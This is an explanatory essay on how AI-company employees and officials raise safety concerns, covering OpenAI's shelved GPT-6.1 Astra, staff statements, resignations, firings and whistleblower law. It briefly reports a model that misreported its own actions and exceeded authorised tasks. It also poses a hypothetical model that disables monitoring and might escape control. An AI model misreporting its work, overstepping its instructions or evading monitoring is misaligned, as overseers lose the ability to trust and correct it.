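Hirschman also saw that people can't always escape a problem by leaving. Unlike a customer who switches to another make of car, a researcher who quits an AI developer still has to live in a world with its models. This is a reason to stay and argue, but it can also become an excuse, since the worse the company behaves, the more important its worried employees may think it is that they remain.

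### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is one of the clearest public cases of an internal safety standard changing a major decision. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

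The model was better than its predecessor in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. The gains might have made up for the failures if OpenAI had weighed all the results together, but a separate safety requirement prevented that.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the behaviour during testing and that OpenAI then abandoned the launch. Jain gave the company's explanation. It is not publicly known who made the final decision, whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee was involved. It is therefore hard to say whether the researchers had to push for the cancellation or simply reported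 a failed test.

OpenAI had already built formal stopping points into its process. In August it said it could not rule out that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block such a model before the company's own staff used it. Checks like these help employees with concerns a great deal, because whoever wants to go ahead has to explain why the model should pass, rather than the worried employee having to persuade everyone else to stop.

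Other pressures favored the same decision. OpenAI was under investigation in California over the Hugging Face hack, and customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The decision also hurt the company less than it first seemed to, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The standard probably mattered, but this case isn't evidence that it would have stopped a model that was safe enough to sell yet dangerous in some less visible way.

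### The board against the staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but that was not enough to make the decision last.

The directors had the power to act and had received detailed complaints. Transformer describes reports that Altman had made one board member falsely believe that another wanted a third removed, and that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had compiled a list of 20 times he thought Altman had misled executives. But the directors did not share this evidence with the staff, and they had few allies among the people who ran the company day to day.

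About 95 percent of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Many threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The offer made their threat unusually credible, since almost the whole company could have left together and continued their work elsewhere. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

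The staff had several reasons to take Altman's side. The dismissal was sudden and barely explained, and it endangered a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich. Even Sutskever signed the letter. The board's stated complaint was about honesty and did not concern any particular model, so the episode was not a straightforward vote on safety.

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its employees. Directors who expect to use this power need to know beforehand what they can tell the staff and which senior managers will support them. The episode also shows that collective action by employees can defeat oversight as well as strengthen it.

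An investigation later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. The Washington Post reported that employees could not give the investigators information confidentially. Four of the safety-minded employees who later left OpenAI, including Leike, appear to have been among the few who did not sign the letter, although Leike did call on the board to resign. All four were gone by mid-May.

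### Pacing the Frontier

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of several developers published the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories at one count and 1,224 at another. The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then exceed people's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone.

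They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz credits the letter's wording for much of its support. The signatories called for preparation instead of immediate action. They used the word "pace", which is less contentious than "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the possibility of human extinction. People who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Dean Ball, who had proposed the deal on preempting state laws and now works at OpenAI, signed, saying he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it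 would be negligent not to have a plan for it.

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. Leike signed too, as an employee of Anthropic. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of names with each company's staff on LinkedIn on 28 July:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
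| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Half of these 1,095 people worked at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing. The shares are low partly because the staff totals include sales, legal and other staff, while the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. OpenAI's 3.3 percent is still far below the 95 percent who had backed Altman in 2023. The company was much smaller then, and the 2023 letter included a threat to leave, which the 2026 signatories did not make.

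OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Altman said in a podcast interview that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. The signatories had asked for the means to slow down, but CNN's headline said they wanted a slowdown, which shows how easily careful wording can be misreported.

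Companies could easily endorse the statement because it asked somebody else to act and did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything. A text that the chief executive signs is also closer to joint lobbying than to a challenge from the staff. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, saw this gap and wrote in his comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The statement did make it harder for executives to dismiss the worry as coming from outsiders who don't understand the technology. Signatories could also see how many others shared their concern, which is useful to anyone looking for allies.

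The government's response has been weaker. The administration has shown little public sign of taking up the request for an international effort. The White House accord in September dealt with individual companies instead.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the signatories' claims and then turned the request into specific proposals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues suggest measures such as developing technology to verify agreements between rivals and giving the government a better view of automated AI research. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but think the country should prepare for it. Employees who publish a broad request can leave the specific proposals to others, as long as someone writes them.

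### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

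This could have been a result of staff pressure. Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had described alarm inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Some employees thought they could still fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Some also feared that executives were out of touch with the risks and would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

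But Anthropic had made the decision before that report appeared. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. *Pacing the Frontier* came earlier, so it could have contributed, but Amodei had signed it himself and may have wanted to slow down regardless of his staff's views. Nobody outside the company has shown how much those views mattered.

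The size of the concession is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original start date or the plan behind it, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't worried about the cost, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

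The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay in pretraining. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is low because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. On this estimate, it takes two to three weeks of delay in pretraining to postpone these capabilities by one day.

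Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that employees who want to slow AI progress should ask what a new model may be used for, as well as when its training starts.

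### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026, then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on 8 September, writing on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that he was leaving the industry.

Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a departing Anthropic researcher's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he considered the company's safety work sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, so moving to a more careful employer could not solve the problem.

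Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, also supported Coxon's account. Their replies made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee who had worked there for only a couple of months.

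More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Lawmakers reacted within days:

- The Republican senator Ted Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning".
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI.
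- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, each wrote to OpenAI with questions about its agents' behaviour.
- Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He did so later that month, but it has not become law.

The Straits Times reported that the response was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and included lawmakers who seldom speak about AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same legislation.

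That probably gives Coxon too much credit. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were already writing an AI bill, and Thune had said in July that it would cover catastrophic risks. The senators' letters to OpenAI dealt with incidents from the summer. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The resignation brought sudden attention to proposals others had prepared, and at the end of November Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain.

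Coxon's success in getting attention is a poor guide for the next person who resigns, because he had a simple message, recent incidents to support it and senior colleagues willing to confirm it. Someone leaving over a technical dispute about one evaluation would have none of these advantages, and might do more good by staying to argue about the evaluation.

### Whether safety staff restrain their employers

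Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a worried person should work at a company that is adding to it.

One argument for staying is that decisions such as those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra depended on employees who ran the tests and reported the results. A less careful replacement might have missed the problem or kept quiet. A cautious developer can also influence its rivals. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei hoped the Responsible Scaling Policy would start a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Employees who stay can also keep correcting the public account of what their company knows, as Hubinger did.

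Critics say that employing safety staff is safetywashing because it reassures customers, regulators and new recruits. Coxon argued that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but take part in the race because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly, according to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. If several companies reason this way, each speeds up the others. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's race to the top pushes rivals towards both better safety practices and superintelligence.

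Anthropic's history gives some support to both sides. In 2022 it held back its first Claude chatbot, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race Amodei had feared began anyway. Anthropic's restraint was real and probably cost it billions of dollars, but by March 2024 the company was selling what was, by some measures, the most capable model available.

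Another drawback of staying is that insiders may hide their views. Some privately believe that a saner world would stop developing these systems, but avoid saying so to keep their influence. Opponents of a stop can then point out that hardly any experts are calling for one. *Pacing the Frontier* reduced this problem only slightly, because its wording let people sign without revealing whether they wanted to slow down now.

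Whether an employee should resign depends largely on who would replace them and on whether the company has ever accepted a serious loss because of its safety staff. Employees can judge the second better than outsiders. They can also write down, before the next dispute, which broken promise or ignored finding would make them resign, and give a copy to a friend outside the company who will ask about it later. This offers some protection against the slow change of mind that Meyerson and Scully described.

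## Protecting employees who raise concerns

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Balesni was trying to get rival developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular.

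The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team then asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to delete automatically. It says OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings a week later. Greenblatt, who had helped METR analyse the hack, denies leaking anything to The Information, and so do the three.

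OpenAI said on 9 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it had found a breach of trust beyond anything the three had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

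The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and Korbak says he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access, that nobody did, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

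Their letter made three recommendations:

- keep the promise to embed outside safety assessors in the company,
- preserve people's ability to monitor what frontier models are thinking,
- support open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside ones, with clear rules for how staff may work with them.

OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, welcomes the reply but points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He suggests judging the company by whether it writes good rules on outside contact.

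OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled, and they say they never got a written explanation. Korbak wrote that his managers told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons. The three may also have broken a rule in a way that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

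### Raising a concern and sharing a secret

An employee can tell a manager that a new design will make a model impossible to monitor without revealing anything the company doesn't know, but describing the design to an outsider may give away a trade secret. Balesni's proposal to rival developers fell between these two cases, since he had to discuss a kind of design without revealing OpenAI's own.

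Companies have good reasons to guard such information. Designs are valuable to competitors, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except for model architectures, because it thinks architecture details are especially likely to leak. Governments also want developers to control their staff. SB 53 requires safety frameworks to cover theft of model weights by insiders. A Senate bill would make large military AI contractors report how they vet personnel and handle insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

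Leaks can hurt safety work too. The three researchers say the article in The Information undermined their effort to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a warning. If a company is about to use a model it can't monitor, it is in the public interest for somebody to know, but the company's confidentiality agreement probably covers that information. Whistleblower law lets employees disclose some confidential information to particular people. Under SB 53, those people include the state attorney general but not an outside evaluator. Korbak's complaints to his managers might have qualified for protection, while his conversations with METR would probably have depended on OpenAI's permission.

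### Five questions about a whistleblower law

An employee who wants to know whether a law protects them needs to ask:

- Who does it cover?
- What can they report?
- Who can they report it to?
- How sure do they have to be?
- What can they get if the company punishes them?

Good answers to four of these questions are little use to an employee who is excluded by the fifth. The table compares SB 53, the EU's whistleblower directive as it applies to the AI Act, and the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

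| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending |
| People | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only for breaches of law | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
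| Subjects | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Breaches of federal law involving AI; weaknesses that could allow theft; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The company, public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, company compliance staff |
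| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement and back pay, plus damages in some countries | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 is narrowest in whom it protects. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this probably includes most employees who work on AI safety, but a court could limit it to a few specialists. Other employees can still report a breach of law under California's general whistleblower statute. That includes a company's failure to follow its published safety framework, so an OpenAI engineer who thought the company had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex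 could have told the attorney general with the statute's protection.

Contractors get no such protection, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy supported an early draft of SB 53 partly because of its broad whistleblower rules. She told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed" those rules down.

Under SB 53, the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, but the law also makes retaliation easier to prove when the motive is disputed. According to the text published by FindLaw, the employee has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that dismissed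 a safety researcher over a vague breach of trust would therefore have to explain the breach in court.

Companies that fire employees who have raised concerns nearly always give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company over his dismissal in September 2025. He says he was fired just before he was due to present safety concerns about its Grok chatbot to its leaders. SB 53 took effect too late to cover his dismissal.

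The EU directive covers far more people, and also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over a report. Employees can go to the authorities without telling the company first. They can go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act, usually within three months. But Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for AI workers, warn that member states have put it into national law unevenly. The two expected employees to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority instead of directly to EU officials.

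The European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for reports from people who work with developers of general-purpose models, described in the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions without giving a name. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Employees need to use the inbox rather than the office's public complaints tool, which requires a name and excludes the rules for general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

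The American bill covers the widest range of subjects, but it isn't law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

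Unlike SB 53, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) recommends expanding it to include such failures, citing OpenAI's reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Congress could also weaken state protections before it creates federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package, which had not reached the floor by mid-September, would override state frontier safety laws, including California's. An early draft included whistleblower protections, so employees would need to compare the final wording with the state protections they would lose.

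### When a dangerous deployment is lawful

Suppose a frontier developer lets an unreleased model run training jobs overnight with nobody checking. An engineer on the safety team has seen the model switch off monitoring in tests and thinks it might escape the company's control. No law forbids the arrangement, and the company's safety framework allows it.

Under SB 53 the engineer has a reasonable case. The law counts risks from a developer's own use of a model, so it doesn't matter that no customer has access. The engineer works on safety, so they are probably a covered employee. But they need reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could foreseeably pass SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the worst realistic outcome is $800 million in damage, the law doesn't protect them for reporting the danger. A colleague who maintains the servers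 and noticed the same behaviour might have no protection, because the arrangement is lawful and the colleague doesn't handle safety risks.

The engineer could tell a manager or the attorney general, but according to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. The report might change nothing, even if the engineer keeps their job.

The EU directive would probably not help, because it protects people who report breaches and there is no breach here. Under the test in Better Regulation's *Article 6 Conditions for protection of reporting persons* (2019), the person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. An engineer would therefore be protected if they reasonably but wrongly thought that the arrangement broke the AI Act, but not if they knew it was lawful. Koivula and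 Koch say it is unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use qualify. The directive does cover attempts to get around the purpose of a law, so the engineer's best argument might be that the company was keeping the model in-house to avoid the AI Act's duties.

The American bill would fit this case best. It would also cover the server engineer, and neither would have to show a breach of law or predict 50 casualties. They would need to reasonably believe that the company was failing to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger, so it would help to have raised the problem internally and kept the company's reply. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades, but only for government employees.

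Until Congress acts, an employee in this position should look for a broken rule before describing the problem only as a danger. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the developer promised a review in its framework but never carried it out, the deployment is no longer lawful, and any employee can report it.

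### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Before SB 53, contracts were a more immediate obstacle to AI company employees raising concerns than the lack of a whistleblower law. A confidentiality clause forbids an employee from revealing certain information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if everything in it is already public.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. After press coverage that May, OpenAI said it would not take back departing employees' vested shares and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

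In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop threatening people's shares for it,
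- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation,
- allow staff to discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets,
- not punish staff who share confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

Companies could grant the first of these without revealing anything. The fourth is much harder for them to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed and whether a secret is relevant to a risk. The signatories limited it by saying employees should use an adequate anonymous process where one exists.

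Other OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for a tip. Luskin reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. This complaint had a firmer legal basis than the open letter, because federal rules already forbade companies from obstructing reports to the SEC.

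Some companies then put better rules in writing. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But in July 2025 the *AI Safety Index*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that only OpenAI, of seven developers, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

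SB 53 has since made part of this compulsory. A frontier developer can't use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in a report. LawAI warns that companies might still work out who wrote a report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel.

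OpenAI's published policy did not prevent the confusion in October 2026. Policies on raising concerns mostly cover how staff can report a problem inside the company, but Korbak and Balesni needed to know what they could tell an outside safety organisation as part of their jobs.

### How often retaliation happens

Estimates of retaliation in other industries vary widely. In the *Global Business Ethics Survey* by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, 79 percent of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. The survey defined retaliation broadly, counting being ignored or left out by colleagues. In *Blowing the Whistle*, a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of federal employees who had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats.

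The rate looks higher among people who exposed major scandals. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed to have been fired, to have quit under pressure or to have had their duties changed significantly. Those cases became public, often because nobody inside had fixed the problem, so they are weak evidence of what happens to somebody who raises a routine concern with a manager. The whistleblowers' position was closer to that of a researcher who accuses a frontier developer in the press.

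A legal remedy doesn't guarantee success either. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies protection against retaliation, with a burden of proof much like SB 53's. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) found that employees won only 3.6 percent of initial decisions in the first three years and 6.5 percent of appeals to a judge. Officials often rejected cases because the law didn't cover the employee, the employer or the subject. SB 53's narrow definitions could have the same effect.

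### How often reports lead to action

NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for companies, found that its typical client substantiated about 45 percent of the internal reports it investigated in 2023. Most of the reports concerned workplace matters such as harassment or misuse of company property, which are easier to check than a claim that a model is dangerous. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A high number of reports may therefore mean that staff trust the system.

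Reports to regulators can be very valuable, but most achieve little. Luskin cites an analysis of US government fraud cases from 1987 to 2023 in which whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, about 70 percent of the money recovered. But the SEC received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 financial year and paid awards to only 68 people, about one for every 270 tips. This ratio understates how useful tips are, because the awards were for earlier cases and the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. Even so, it suggests that a small number of well-documented reports produce most of the benefit.

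An employee raising safety concerns at an AI company has some disadvantages compared with someone reporting fraud. The SEC has investigators, clear rules and the power to impose large penalties. No American agency has comparable powers over an AI system that is dangerous but lawful.

### What help an employee can get in advance

Employees make their most damaging mistakes, such as copying the wrong files or confiding in someone the law doesn't recognise as a recipient of protected disclosures, before they report anything. The most useful support is therefore available early and doesn't require them to reveal a secret.

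The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded, offers a service called Third Opinion. An employee anonymously sends a question that contains no confidential information, and the group finds experts to answer it. For example, the engineer in the case above could ask what tests would show that a model can be trusted without overnight supervision. If the answer is reassuring, the engineer can drop the matter without having accused anybody.

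Psst, another nonprofit, lets people deposit an encrypted record of what they know. They can ask for a lawyer straight away or wait to be contacted if somebody else reports a similar concern. This could help staff at a secretive company, where several people may each have noticed part of a problem.

Employees should get legal advice before any disclosure, and some European countries help them get it. Belgium's human rights institute offers whistleblowers legal and psychological support and help with legal costs. American employees depend more on nonprofits and on lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award. Donors could fund lawyers before a crisis, since a researcher who has just lost a salary and unvested shares may have trouble finding one.

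Some standard advice carries risks. Koivula and Koch suggest that an employee who has to preserve evidence should photograph a work screen with a personal phone, because the company might detect a screenshot. Taking the photo could break company rules even if the later report is lawful, so it is safer to ask a lawyer first. They also recommend Signal for talking to lawyers and support groups. That is sensible for private advice, but OpenAI's inquiry shows how an employer may regard disappearing messages between an employee and an outside researcher. Staff who deal with evaluators as part of their jobs should use a company-approved channel and keep the permission in writing.

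Developers could themselves remove much of the uncertainty about what employees may tell evaluators. Before evaluators arrive, a company can specify which staff may speak to them, through which channels, which subjects are off limits, and who will settle doubtful cases. It can also promise written reasons to anyone it dismisses over contact with an evaluator, and have a director who wasn't involved review the decision. The company could still fire someone who gave away a model's design.

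## Acting on safety concerns from inside a regulator

An employee who thinks an AI model is dangerous has to persuade a company that wants to sell it. Officials at a regulator or an AI security institute are better placed because their job is to look for the danger. But they serve elected ministers and must treat every company fairly, so they can't simply pursue the AI policy they prefer.

### What officials can properly influence

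Ministers leave many decisions to their staff, including some important ones. An official who plans the tests for a new model can add one for whether it tampers with its own monitoring. The same official may write up the results. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in three runs out of ten. The official could accurately write that the model usually fails, but a minister also needs to know that an attacker can try again. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success.

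Officials also recommend what to publish, and they interpret duties that lawmakers left vague. For example, someone at the AI Office has to decide how hard a developer must look for a qualified outside evaluator before the EU's code of practice excuses it from having one. Officials draw up consultation lists too. If they ask only large developers about a proposed rule, they will hear a lot about its costs and little about the accidents it might prevent.

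The law limits what officials can do about a safety concern. An official can interpret a vague duty but can't create a new one, and a body that only tests models can't order a recall. Officials also have to be impartial. Britain's Civil Service Code requires civil servants to base their advice on the evidence, including inconvenient facts, and to carry out decisions they argued against.

Ministers have the right to make a bad decision. An official who loses the argument can come back with new evidence, ask for the decision in writing, file a formal dissent or resign. Hiding a test result or deliberately stalling the minister's policy would be wrong even if the official were right about the danger, because voters can't remove an official who does this and turns out to be mistaken.

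### Activists inside government

The sociologist David Pettinicchio's *Institutional Activism* (2012) describes people who use their position inside an institution to advance a cause they share with campaigners outside it. Pettinicchio's later work covers American disability rights, where insiders acted before outside campaigners did. In 1973 Senate staff added a short clause to a job training bill. The clause banned discrimination against disabled people in federally funded programmes, and hardly anyone had lobbied for it. Government lawyers then drafted strong regulations, which went unsigned under two administrations. In April 1977 disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco, and the responsible secretary signed the rules after more than three weeks.

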